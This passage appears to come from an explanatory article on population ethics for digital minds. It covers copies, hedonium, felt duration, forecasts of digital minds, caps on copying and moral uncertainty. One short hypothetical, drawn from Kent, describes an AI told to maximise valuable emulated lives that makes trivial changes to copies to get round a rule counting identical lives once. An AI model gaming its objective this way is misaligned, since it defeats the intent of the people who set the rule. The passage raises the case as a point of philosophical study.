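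Some of these concern resources. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Hardware could also run a mind thousands of times faster than a brain. Faster minds need more hardware, at first roughly in proportion to their speed, so speed adds little welfare per unit of hardware. But it would let one individual live thousands of subjective years in a calendar year. Since that individual may already exist, the benefit counts even on person-affecting views.

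Other gains come from changing what a mind feels or wants. Hunger, boredom and tolerance limit human pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom also suspect that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose every chance to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, and no single meal or mating can gain it as much. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, they could build a mind with a strong desire that is already satisfied, such as that there be at least fourteen stars. Some philosophers would refuse to count such a desire, but Shulman and Bostrom think virtual versions of love, knowledge and achievement could satisfy stricter accounts of welfare.

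The size of a mind might matter most for the total view. The highest total comes from enormous numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs as it gets bigger, and from a few giant minds if welfare grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, although a theory that defines well-being by human experience might imply that they are.

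*Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion*, an online post, argues that the real trade-off concerns how small a mind can be and still count, so the total view might recommend a universe full of "joyously ecstatic shrimp". It adds that the minds that create a society's wealth need not be the ones that make it valuable. If machines that feel nothing can do the work, the total view gives no reason to create a vast population of toiling minds. A commenter replied that this replaces one repugnant picture with another, which he called "Happy Goo", and saw that as a good reason to stop aiming to maximise conscious states.

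*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes several of the nine paths. It objects that rapid copying increases the number of digital minds without making them more efficient, individually or as a group. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which is fine according to hedonism but makes for a poor life if a good life needs a balance of different goods. The post also questions whether one conscious mind can feel more intense pleasure than another. These objections weaken individual paths, but the argument needs only one path to work, and low running costs alone would be enough for a large effect.

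Competition gives nobody a reason to build super-beneficiaries for their own sake. If engineers could design minds that got a thousand times as much welfare from resources as the workers in Hanson's crowded future do, the workers' total welfare would be at most a thousandth of what the same resources could support. On the total view, that future would then be very wasteful.

### The utility monster

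Super-beneficiaries also make the total view harder to accept. Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from every sacrifice than the victims lose, and objected that utilitarians would have to let it consume everyone else. Parfit replied that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life. He thought a huge population raises the same problem in a form we can easily imagine. In a crowded future, many small claims would together outweigh everyone else's, as the monster's single large claim does.

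If digital minds can be super-beneficiaries, utility monsters could actually exist. Shulman and Bostrom say that, once such minds exist, a simple utilitarian would have to give them all resources and let humanity perish when humans are no longer useful. Our running example leaves out this outcome by assuming that existing humans fare equally well in every future. A planner who maximised total welfare would not guarantee that, because the resources that keep humans comfortable would produce more welfare elsewhere.

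Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. Many people who would never allow anyone to sacrifice humans still think scarce help should go where it does the most good. If a month of aid for one human could provide decades of life for digital minds, that principle favours the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for a division of resources that both sides could accept, and also discuss whether we have reason not to create such beings.

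### Do pleasure and pain cost the same?

A technology that produces pleasure very efficiently might produce pain just as efficiently. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, calls hardware that yields as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy "hedonium", and its painful counterpart "dolorium". If a civilisation spent even a modest share of its resources on either, the result would swamp all the pleasure and pain in human and animal lives. The total would then be close to

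(hedonium × H) − (dolorium × D)

where H is the pleasure per unit of energy and D the pain. Shulman's default guess is that H equals D, because both make similar demands on memory, attention and decision-making. The fact that animals have more urgent dangers than opportunities is beside the point, since nobody would be designing these minds to survive and reproduce.

If he is right, the total is positive as long as more resources go to pleasure than to pain, and he thinks even quite weak benevolence could achieve that. If pain took a tenth of the resources that an equal amount of pleasure takes, each unit of resources used for pain would cancel ten units used for pleasure.

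One commenter argued that pain probably takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and stimulating a nerve easily causes terrible pain but nothing causes joy as easily. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to damage, and that designers of artificial minds would not have to keep the connection. The Center for Reducing Suffering raises a different doubt, that on some Epicurean views pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone, so no state would be as good as the worst suffering is bad.

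Knutsson thinks it may not make sense to ask whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient. To compare the energy efficiency of fear and pride, we would first have to ask what a unit of each was, and he sees the same problem with pleasure and pain. He adds that even if the two took the same energy to run, it would not follow that they were equally easy to design. The difficulty of defining units affects every total in this section that weighs happiness against misery, so it is a problem for defenders of the total view as well as for Shulman.

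### Replies on behalf of competition

The calculations compare a market with a planner who knows the welfare curve and wants the highest total. Real planners may want power, obedient workers or the comfort of a few owners. On the logarithmic curve with a fixed stock of resources, a planner does better than the crowded future with any population between about 120 billion and 10 trillion minds, so its aims matter more than its precision. If a planner would either pick the best population or use the resources for something that has no welfare, its expected total is higher than the market's only if the chance of good aims is above about 14%. If bad aims would produce a total of −20 trillion instead of zero, that chance has to be above about 32%.

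A second reply is that a market leaves room for generosity. Owners will have large incomes from land and energy, and some may care about welfare. If altruists controlled 1% of the resources and could build minds a thousand times as efficient as the crowded workers, they would add 100 trillion, ten times the total of everyone else. Without such technology, altruists with 10% of the resources could still raise the overall total from +10 trillion to about +16 trillion by supporting ordinary minds at the best level.

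In a related argument about the long-term future, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* claims that only a narrow range of possible futures would be mostly great, and that the most likely way to reach one is for some people to agree on what is good and trade with those who want other things. Putting a single planner in charge removes these trading partners, which is dangerous if the planner is wrong about what is good.

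The weakness of this reply is that altruists who spend on others lose ground to competitors who don't. If altruists spend 1% of their wealth a year on happy minds and their rivals reinvest everything, the altruists' wealth relative to their rivals' falls to about 37% of its original level after a century. They could reinvest first and spend later, but only if they, or the copies that inherit their wealth, still hold the same values then. A commenter on Shulman's post expected open competition to produce little hedonium or dolorium, because selection favours whoever reproduces fastest.

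The same commenter thought the two would tend to appear together. Where powerful groups care about pleasure, their rivals can demand resources by threatening to create pain. Shulman asked in reply whether such threats would be more common than promises of great pleasure. If they were, a market in which a few altruists fund happy minds would also reward anyone who could credibly threaten to create miserable ones.

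## Do a trillion copies count as a trillion lives?

On the total view, the crowded future is worth +10 trillion only if it contains ten trillion lives. Ems are harder to count than humans, who each have a separate body and history, because Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a small number of people. If 500 people supplied the whole population, there would be 20 billion copies of each. Someone could agree that more welfare makes an outcome better and still doubt that the twenty-billionth copy of a person adds as much as the first.

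### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences that feel alike, which he calls Duplication, or a single experience, which he calls Unification. He defends Duplication.

Bostrom's main argument concerns copying a brain that is in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the suffering gives us no reason to object. He finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact duplicate of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case random processes have probably already produced every possible human brain state. If Unification is also true, nothing we do could create any pain or pleasure.

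If Bostrom is right, each running copy adds its full welfare, provided the copies are separate. To work out what separates them, he imagines a computer that runs a mind, and then slides insulation lengthwise through every wire and component until there are two computers. He argues that the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond to a different input on its own. By the same reasoning, a machine that does every small calculation twice and merges the results after each step runs only one mind. Bostrom also thinks that leaky insulation or unreliable parts could produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85, whose experiences feel no different from a whole mind's.

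The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, describes a case in which many people are drawn to the other answer. Alice and many other 21-year-olds are dying, and there is just time to scan their brains. We can either emulate the rest of Alice's life N times or emulate the rest of N different people's lives once each. All the lives are equally good, and the emulations run on isolated computers, so they never affect anyone else. If each life has value V, both options are worth NV. Running Alice N times is cheaper because it needs only one scan, so apparently we should choose it.

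Kent names two intuitions against valuing identical copies as highly as different lives. According to *replication inferiority*, N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives. According to *replication futility*, they are worth no more than one run. Futility doesn't depend on Unification, because someone can believe that each run is a separate experience and still think that repeating it adds no value. Kent finds it hard to escape the feeling that a billion identical Alices would be less good to have created than a billion different people. He would be grateful for an extra year of life, but hardly more grateful to learn that the same year would also run on other computers.

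The usual reason for diminishing value does not explain this feeling. An eleventh orange pleases us less because we have already eaten ten, but neither Alice nor anyone else ever encounters the other runs. Kent suggests that fairness may play a part, since Alice gets N lives while the others get none. Fairness is a reason to choose the others, but it doesn't make Alice's later lives worth less than her first.

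Bostrom's pain case is also a problem for futility. If a repeated happy life adds nothing, a repeated life of agony should add nothing either, and few people would accept that. Someone who thinks repeated pain adds up but repeated pleasure doesn't has to explain the difference.

### When copies stop being identical

Bostrom notes that two copies of a program stay in lockstep if they start in the same state, receive the same inputs and run on deterministic machines. Kent has to assume these conditions too, and even gives every run of Alice the same list of random numbers.

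Working copies would rarely meet these conditions. An employer gains nothing by paying two copies of a lawyer to read the same contract in the same simulated office and reach the same opinion. Copies are useful when they do different jobs, and their experiences stop being identical as soon as one opens a different document.

We can only guess how far copies will drift apart. Two copies that spend an afternoon on similar tax returns and are then deleted may never differ much. Copies that run for years among different friends and colleagues might end up with very different lives.

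A rule that excludes only exact duplicates therefore makes little difference to the crowded future, because all ten trillion minds count if each does at least slightly different work. But Kent shows that this rule is hard to defend. Suppose a second run of Alice differs from the first only because a glitch briefly changes the shade of one pixel in her visual field. If an exact copy would have added nothing, this one can hardly add the value of a whole life.

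He also imagines telling an AI to fill the universe with as many valuable emulated lives as possible. It would look for the life easiest to emulate and run it everywhere. If we then told it that identical lives count only once, it would make trivial changes to each copy. To prevent this, we would need a measure of how different two lives are and a rule for how value depends on the difference.

Kent provides neither, and he warns that a measure of similarity could imply that some groups of living people count for less because their lives are alike. He suggests treating any two existing human lives as infinitely far apart, though he is less sure about two worker ants. He adds that the lives in the repugnant conclusion may be very alike because they are so drab. If so, replication inferiority or futility offers a way to avoid the conclusion.

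### The saturation view

The philosopher William MacAskill, with Christian Tarsney, proposes a theory of this kind in *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft. He begins with two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people have excellent and extremely different lives, and some are slightly better off than others. Homogeneity has the same number of people, all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety.

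Most theories favour Homogeneity. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of the best-off person would make that world better and give it the same welfare levels as Homogeneity. So if only welfare levels matter, Homogeneity is better than Variety. MacAskill thinks this is a mistake. He asks whether you would rather relive the best possible moment forever, without ever getting bored, or have many different wonderful experiences. He thinks most of us would choose the variety.

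His theory places every possible kind of experience or life on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each happy experience lights up its own spot and the area around it. A spot gets brighter as the welfare there increases, up to a fixed limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of the map, minus a similar total for misery. This resembles a variable-value view with a separate limit for each kind of experience instead of one for the whole population.

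Unlike Unification, the saturation view gives substantial value to duplicates. In a later post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill says that a second identical life adds almost as much value as the first. A second life with one trivial difference also adds almost as much, so a planner gains nothing by making trivial changes to copies.

To avoid the repugnant conclusion, MacAskill has to assume that experiences barely above zero can light only a small part of the map. He argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, do not exist in a barely pleasant form. He also argues that we should design the map to fit our considered judgments, including the judgment that the repugnant conclusion is wrong. The second argument will not persuade anyone who, like Huemer, accepts that conclusion. The first is weaker for whole lives, because a roller-coaster life can contain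 creative insight and still be barely worth living. MacAskill prefers to apply the theory to experiences, and he accepts the roller-coaster version of the repugnant conclusion.

### Ten trillion copies of 500 people

Under the saturation view, the value of the crowded future depends on how quickly a spot on the map fills up. In one of MacAskill's examples, filling a spot halfway takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. At that rate, repetition would barely reduce the value of 20 billion copies of each person, and the crowded future would still be worth about +10 trillion.

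A simplified version shows what happens if spots fill faster. Suppose all the copies of one person belong to one kind, and the 500 kinds do not overlap. If the copies have a combined welfare of W, let their value be

K × W / (K + W)

This is close to W when W is small, and it never exceeds K. In the crowded future, W is 20 billion for each person. If the sparse future consists of copies of the same 500 people, with 100 million copies of each at +100, W is 10 billion. With K at one billion, the crowded future is worth about 476 billion and the sparse future about 455 billion.

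Repetition shrinks both totals enormously but doesn't change their order. The crowded future stays slightly ahead because this version counts how good each life is only through its contribution to W. But if the sparse future drew on 527 people instead of 500, that small increase in variety would make it worth more than the crowded one.

The ranking of the two futures also changes if we add MacAskill's assumption about low welfare. If lives at +1 can reach only a tenth of the limit for their kind, the crowded future is worth about 50 billion, roughly a ninth of the sparse future's value.

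Miserable copies are a bigger problem. If one large industry employed 240 billion copies of a single worker, each with a welfare of −20, they would subtract 4.8 trillion from the world's value on the total view. If the badness of misery approaches a limit in the same way as the goodness of happiness, with the limit K at one billion, they would subtract just under one billion. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. He could count all misery in full, but then enough very mild misery would outweigh any amount of bliss.

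Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that any view on which art or nature is valuable in itself has similar implications. He also compares the move to choosing a varied life over one that endlessly repeats its best moment, even though some moments of the varied life are worse. But you would enjoy the variety in your own life, whereas no one lives all ten trillion lives in the crowded future. MacAskill answers that utilitarians have often denied that the boundaries between people matter much.

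A commenter on his post suggested instead that people may need relationships with others unlike themselves to live well. If so, a world of clones would have lower welfare, and the total view could explain what is wrong with it without any new theory. The best future might still consist of many copies of an improved Earth, but the commenter found that much less troubling than copies of one person.

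### Does a faster mind have more welfare?

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a digital mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would have about 1,000 times as much welfare per day. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), argues that we have no good reason to believe this.

Everyone agrees that a longer pain is worse, but "longer" could mean clock time or how long the pain feels. Mogensen notes that beliefs about time don't matter in themselves. Someone who was in pain for six minutes is no better off for thinking it was five. If felt duration matters, it must be because of something in the experience itself, and he considers two theories of what that is.

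According to one theory, events seem to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said a few seconds felt like five minutes. Mogensen accepts that racing thoughts might change how intense a pain is, but he sees no reason for their speed alone to make the pain worse.

He discusses the other theory in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of the paper. On this theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it contains more of them. More frames might mean more bursts of pain and fewer gaps between them. But the pain would then be worse because it filled more clock time, so this does not show that felt duration matters.

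Many people reply that running the same simulation of a person in pain at half the speed can't make the pain twice as bad, because the person can't tell the difference. Mogensen answers that two pains can be indistinguishable without being equally bad. Each instant of a one-second pain can be paired with an instant of a two-second pain that feels exactly the same, yet the two-second pain is worse.

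A commenter on the summary pointed out that lowering a chip's clock speed only lengthens the pauses between its steps. If the simulated person feels nothing during the pauses, the pauses matter no more than a period of unconsciousness, and the slower run contains no more pain. On this account, the amount of experience depends on the steps, which is close to saying that felt time is what counts after all.

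Mogensen allows that someone may yet find a theory that explains why felt duration matters. The researcher Jason Schukraft had estimated a 70% chance that animals differ in the speed of their experience in morally relevant ways, and Mogensen thinks 10–30% is more plausible.

Whether welfare is counted by felt time or clock time affects how a planner should use hardware. If running costs are proportional to speed, as Hanson assumed, a given budget produces the same total welfare at any speed when felt time counts. When clock time counts, a mind slowed to a thousandth of normal speed has the same daily welfare at a thousandth of the cost, so the total view would recommend running enormous numbers of minds as slowly as possible.

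### How much a small mind counts

The total view also requires comparing minds of different sizes, since enough tiny minds would have more total welfare than any given number of people. The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls the insect version of this problem the "rebugnant conclusion".

One response is to give small minds less weight, but this may count their smallness twice. If a simple mind's pleasures are faint, its welfare level is already low. An extra discount makes sense only if size affects something that the welfare level leaves out. Bostrom's fractions of a mind would be an example, since two minds can have the same kind of pleasure in different quantities. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3* treats a similar possibility, that minds differ in their degree of consciousness, as an open question.

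Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities offers one way to assign weights. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, scores AI systems from 1 to 3 on each of five traits:

- stable goals
- a coherent personality
- the ability to deal with a complex environment
- the ability to learn and grow
- general intelligence

Shiller adds the scores, squares the sum and divides by 225. A system with top marks has a weight of 1, one that scores 2 on every trait has a weight of 0.44, and the lowest possible weight is 0.11. He squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce each other. An intelligent system, for example, can make better use of an ability to act in the world.

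These weights measure how much a system resembles a mind from the outside, and Shiller takes no position on whether it feels anything, so they are weak evidence about welfare. They might be better evidence of how people will react to AI systems, which is one reason he gives for choosing traits that anyone can observe.

### How many digital minds to expect

Shiller uses two methods to estimate how many digital minds there will be. The first predicts how many people and companies will adopt products such as virtual friends and AI office workers. The second forecasts the supply of AI chips and estimates how many minds they could run. Together they suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. His 95% range covers several orders of magnitude, and he warns that the sudden arrival of artificial general intelligence could make the projections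 wrong.

Even "billions" of digital minds would be about a thousandth of the crowded future's population. Shiller expects computing power to be plentiful, so his projections depend mainly on how many digital minds people want. They don't necessarily conflict with Hanson's forecast, because they stop at 2050 and Hanson describes where competition would eventually lead. In Shiller's median case, most digital minds are companions and assistants, whose numbers depend on how many humans there are to use them. In the average across all possibilities, most are characters in simulations and replacements for office workers, because a few unlikely scenarios contain huge numbers of these.

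Shiller counts digital minds by their roles. If one model on one group of chips talks to a hundred people as a hundred virtual friends, he counts a hundred minds. Someone who discounts near-copies might count far fewer.

Another approach is to estimate total welfare capacity without counting individuals. Shiller describes a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, *Futures with Digital Minds*, which asked experts how long after the first digital mind it would take for digital minds collectively to match the welfare capacity of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. The survey counted only minds with conscious experience. Welfare capacity combines number, speed and size in one figure, but forecasters still have to decide how much weight to give each. It also measures only how much welfare is possible, so minds with the capacity of a trillion humans could be ecstatic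 or miserable.

### The crowded total under each rule

The table compares the two futures under different counting rules. Except where noted, the same 500 people supply the minds in both futures.

| Counting rule | Crowded future | Sparse future |
|---|---|---|
| Every running copy counts in full | 10 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Exact duplicates count once, and every copy does different work | 10 trillion | 5 trillion |
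| All copies of one person count as one life | 500 | 50,000 |
| Saturation, with a limit of one billion for each kind | 476 billion | 455 billion |
| The same, but 50 million people supply the sparse future | 476 billion | 5 trillion |
| Clock time counts, and the crowded minds run 1,000 times faster | 10 billion | 5 trillion |
| Crowded minds have a weight of 0.44 | 4.4 trillion | 5 trillion |

The clock-time row assumes that a mind has the same amount of experience in either future and that its welfare depends on how much clock time that experience takes.

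The crowded future's total is twice that of the sparse one, so a rule that cuts the relative value of the crowded minds by more than half would rank the sparse future higher. If clock time counts, running the crowded minds just over twice as fast would have this effect. A rule that discounts copies may not change the ranking if both populations are equally repetitive, but open competition tends to produce many copies of a few successful people, so the crowded future would probably be more repetitive.

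## Limits on copying when the right theory is uncertain

Long before anyone settles the disputes about critical levels, welfare and how to count copies, governments may have to decide whether digital minds can copy themselves freely. Suppose a government can either leave copying open, which leads to the crowded future, or cap the number of minds so that each one lives well, which leads to the sparse future. Hanson and Hughes disagreed about a choice like this, and much of their dispute was about whether a cap could work.

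### Could a government enforce a cap?

Hanson thought that keeping wages high would require preventing most uploads from existing, and that this would take population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today". He wrote that in 2006, when China still had its one-child policy.

He imagined an upload called John Smith who wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year per upload, but the legal wage is $100 a year. Paying that wage would cost Smith $1 million a year. Secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year, plus whatever it takes to hide the computers. The copies are unlikely to report him, so the government would have to inspect every computer that can run an upload efficiently, or else estimate how many workers each product requires. It would also need other governments to cooperate, because Smith could move his business to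 a country with no wage law. Hughes agreed that the rules would have to be global.

The temptation to cheat grows with the gap between the legal wage and the running cost. At a legal wage of $10 a year, Smith would save $90,000 a year by cheating, but at $100 he would save $990,000. Hanson therefore found it hard to imagine that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. He guessed that unregulated wages might be $1 a year and that regulated ones could therefore hardly exceed $10.

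Hughes replied that employers already break minimum wage laws, and the remedy is better enforcement. He admitted to speeding to work every day and getting only two tickets in ten years, because catching everyone would take far more police than the public would pay for. If every car had a tracker, enforcement would be cheap, and voters would have to decide whether they really wanted the speed limit. He expected AI to make illegal copying cheaper to detect in the same way, leaving democracies to choose how much surveillance to accept. He granted that they sometimes make such choices badly.

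Hughes wanted limits on reproduction because he thought the right to reproduce has to be balanced against other rights. He also proposed a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that uploads spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves. He accepted that such rules would mean fewer uploads, just as compulsory schooling made it less profitable to have children. The 30% rule would raise the cost of an hour's work by only about 43%, so Smith would gain much less by breaking it than by ignoring a hundredfold wage.

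Hughes's other remedy was redistribution from rich to poor. Hanson asked who would count as poor. A copy of a popular worker earns very little, but the family of copies it belongs to may be rich. If we count each copy separately, a tax on uploads to support unemployed humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Hughes found the question troubling and suggested a legislature with one chamber representing personalities and another representing bodies.

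Redistribution may also need limits on copying. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if every digital mind can claim the same basic income as a human, rapid copying could shrink the payment until it is too small to keep a human alive. They compare this with a world in which people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, and think such a society would surely restrict reproduction. It might issue permits, or require would-be parents to post a bond that covers the child's needs. A bond is more flexible than a fixed cap because it lets the population grow as long as somebody pays for each new mind to live decently.

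In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a later set of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman argue that the law must stop people from creating minds that would not have adequately good lives, because firms and states may lack a parent's sympathy. They accept Hanson's point that this means monitoring private computers. To protect privacy, they suggest that a digital inspector could search a computer, report whether a crime is taking place and discard its memory of everything else. But they warn that encryption might make some things easier to hide.

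If Hanson's tenfold limit is right, no government could maintain the sparse future, where each mind has 200 times the resources of a mind in the crowded future. A cap that gave each mind ten times subsistence would be at the limit of what he thought possible.

### How each view ranks the cap

The table assumes that the government can enforce the cap that leads to the sparse future. It also assumes that nobody in either future is miserable, except where noted.

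| View | Verdict on the cap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Worse | It halves total welfare |
| Average view | Better | Average welfare is 100 instead of 1 |
| Variable-value views | Better if the limit K is below about 9.9 trillion | Extra lives add little in a large population |
| Critical-level views | Better if the bar is above about 0.5 | Lives at +1 add little or make things worse |
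| Critical-range view, from 0 to 10 | Neither better nor worse | The ranking changes within the range |
| Thornley's view | Worse if the crowded lives are drab and painless, unsettled if they are turbulent | Happiness and suffering have no exact exchange rate |
| Parfit's lexical view | Better if only the minds at +100 have the best things in life | Numbers can't make up for losing those things |
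| Narrow person-affecting views | Equally good if no digital mind exists in both futures | Nobody is better or worse off |
| Wide person-affecting views | Worse | The benefits of existing add up as on the total view |
| Meacham's view | Permissible, while open copying is wrong | Some crowded minds have better-off counterparts under the cap |
| Strict Asymmetry | Better if misery is equally common in both futures | Fewer minds means fewer miserable ones |
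| Extra weight on misery | Better if 2% of minds are at −20 and misery counts for more than about 1.23 times as much as happiness | The crowded minds' happiness is easily outweighed |
| Saturation view | Depends on how varied each population is | Similar lives add less value |

Variable-value views tend to favour a cap on digital minds because, as the article *Population Ethics* notes, they come close to the average view when populations are large. This does not hold if the limit K is so high that even trillions of minds count as a small population.

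More of the theories in the table favour the cap than oppose it, but that proves little, because a planner could be almost certain that the total view is right and the others are wrong.

### Weighing theories by confidence

A planner who is unsure which theory is right could follow the one she thinks most likely. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, object that if she has many theories to choose from, the most likely one might have only a 10% chance of being right. She might then choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another.

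They prefer to treat moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty. A cyclist locks her bike even if the chance of theft on any given day is below 5%, because losing the bike would be much worse than turning a key. The planner can multiply an option's value under each theory by her confidence in that theory, then add the results to get the option's expected moral value. She chooses the option with the highest expected moral value.

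Suppose she thinks the only candidates are the total view and a critical-level view with a bar of 5. On the total view, the crowded future is better by 5 trillion. On the critical-level view, the sparse future is better by 44.75 trillion, because the crowded future is worth −40 trillion and the sparse one +4.75 trillion. If p is her confidence in the total view, the crowded future has the higher expected value only when

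5p > 44.75 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 90%. At 80%, the crowded future has an expected value of zero and the sparse future 4.95 trillion.

The two theories differ only in what they subtract for each life, so averaging them by confidence gives a critical-level view with an average bar. With 10% confidence in a bar of 5, the average bar is 0.5, which is roughly where the ranking of the two futures reverses. Even a planner who is 99% sure of the total view should choose the sparse future if she has 1% confidence in a bar of 51, because her average bar is then 0.51.

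### What happens at very large scales

The average view has much less influence on expected value when populations are large. Greaves and Ord consider adding one person, whose life is worth living but below average, to a growing population. On the average view and on variable-value views, the harm shrinks toward zero because one newcomer barely affects a huge average. On presentist and necessitarian views, adding her makes no difference. On the total view, the gain equals her welfare however many other people there are. So if the planner has any confidence in the total view, adding her has the higher expected value once the population is large enough. Greaves and Ord reach similar results about whether to accept a risk of extinction to benefit people alive now and whether to pay to start new civilisations on other planets.

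The same thing happens in our example if the planner splits her confidence between the total and average views. Suppose that, in a world of eight billion people, one extra point of welfare for one person is worth the same on both views. A point of average welfare is then worth eight billion points of total welfare. The sparse future's lead of 99 points on the average view is worth about 0.8 trillion, while the crowded future's lead on the total view is 5 trillion. The crowded future therefore has the higher expected value if the planner is at least 14% confident in the total view. If both populations were a thousand times larger, a confidence of 0.016% would be enough.

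The stakes also grow with population on critical-level views, so the crowded future isn't necessarily the safer choice. Greaves and Ord say that when a planner takes those views seriously, one of them may determine the choice instead of the total view. In our example, 14% confidence in the total view is enough to favor the crowded future when the alternative is the average view, but even 89% is not enough when the alternative is a view with a critical level of 5.

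Views on which all the options are equally good have no influence, however confident the planner is in them. Suppose she is 99.9% sure of a narrow person-affecting view and must choose between two futures that she thinks would have no digital minds in common. On that view she has no reason to prefer either future, so her choice depends entirely on the remaining 0.1% of her confidence. Someone who agrees with Narveson that creating happy minds is no gain could therefore act on sums that she is almost certain are irrelevant.

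Many people will take such results as evidence against the method. Greaves and Ord have "some sympathy" with this reaction, and they acknowledge that the method leads to its own versions of the repugnant conclusion. They also exclude theories that rank outcomes in a circle or leave some comparisons open, so their result doesn't cover the critical-range view, Thornley's view or Parfit's lexical view. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) devotes a chapter to incomparability and fanaticism, the problem that a very unlikely theory can determine a decision if the stakes are high enough under that theory.

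### Are the theories' scales comparable?

Expected moral value requires a common scale, and theories of population ethics don't provide one. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare +50 with sixteen people at +25. The first group has a total of 200 and an average of 50, and the second has a total of 400 and an average of 25. With equal confidence in the total and average views, the second group seems to win, because it is 200 better on the total view and only 25 worse on the average view. But we could multiply every value on the average view by a million without changing how it ranks anything, and then the first group would win.

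Sometimes the content of two theories suggests a common scale. The total view and the critical-level view agree on how good it is to give an extra point of welfare to someone who will exist anyway, so we can use that point as the unit for both. This choice is fairly natural, and the 90% threshold depends on it. The average view is harder to match, because on that view an extra point for one person matters less when there are more people. We based the unit on eight billion people for convenience, and any other population size would have given a different answer.

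Another method is to rescale each theory so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on all of them. If the two futures are the only options, each theory then has the same amount at stake, so the crowded future needs only 50% confidence in the total view instead of 90%. Adding the option of creating no digital minds raises the threshold to 67%. An option nobody intends to choose could therefore change the decision, which is odd. Applying the method to all possible outcomes would avoid this, but Greaves and Ord say that is difficult to define precisely.

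The choice of scale also determines how much the average view matters when many other minds exist elsewhere. The average view then ranks our options almost as a critical-level view would, and *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* argues that the real number of individuals whom our choices can't affect may be large enough for this to matter in practice. With a fixed unit, the average view would have almost no influence, because no choice could change the average of such a large population by much. If we instead stretched every theory to the same range, confidence in the average view would count like confidence in a critical-level view.

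### Bargaining between theories

A planner could also imagine a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. If 70 delegates represent the total view, 30 represent a critical level of 5, and the crowded and sparse futures are the only options, the crowded future wins by 70 votes to 30. This vote doesn't require a common scale, but the minority has no effect on the outcome, even though it has much more at stake on the scale used earlier.

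Bargaining becomes useful when there are more options. Suppose we add a milder cap that gives each mind ten times subsistence and therefore allows a trillion minds. On the logarithmic welfare curve used earlier to find the best population, each mind would have a welfare of about +44. The table gives the value of each outcome in trillions, except in the last row, which gives average welfare.

| | Open copying | Milder cap | Sparse future |
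|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +10 | +44 | +5 |
| Critical level of 5 | −40 | +39 | +4.75 |
| Critical level of 20 | −190 | +24 | +4 |
| Average view | +1 | +44 | +100 |

Delegates for the total view and both critical-level views would vote for the milder cap, so the planner doesn't have to decide how likely each of these views is. The milder cap is also better than both futures on the critical-range view with a range of 0 to 10. Delegates for the average view would still prefer the sparse future, though Hanson's argument about enforcement suggests that future couldn't be achieved.

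These results depend on the welfare curve and on the assumption that minds share a fixed stock of resources. If a mind's welfare stays above zero however few resources it has, the milder cap's total could be about 7.4 trillion, and the total view would favour open copying again. It could also favour open copying if extra workers produce nearly as much as they consume.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a different compromise, between humans and digital minds that turn resources into welfare very efficiently. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and a split that gives humans 0.01% and the digital minds the rest. On the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. It may also be over 90% as good for humans as having everything, since digital minds could make the economy many orders of magnitude richer. Bostrom and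 Shulman later suggested that there is a plausible, though weaker, case for giving living humans control of as much as 10%.

Bostrom and Shulman add that on total views it doesn't matter where or when good lives exist, so most of the digital minds' share might lie in distant galaxies. That would suit humans who care mainly about what happens nearby. It would not satisfy someone who believes in a critical level, because lives below that level make the universe worse wherever they are. With a critical level of 5, giving just over a tenth of the resources to crowded minds at +1 and the rest to minds at +100 would be worse than creating no digital minds. Splitting resources therefore works best if the minds on both sides live well.

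The other difficulty is making the agreement last once digital minds vastly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. Deliberately shaping a mind's values may seem wrong, as it would if parents genetically engineered a child's values. Shulman and Bostrom reply that engineers who build a mind have no natural default to rely on and must give it some preferences. They also think a gentle preference for respecting humans need not cause the mind inner conflict.

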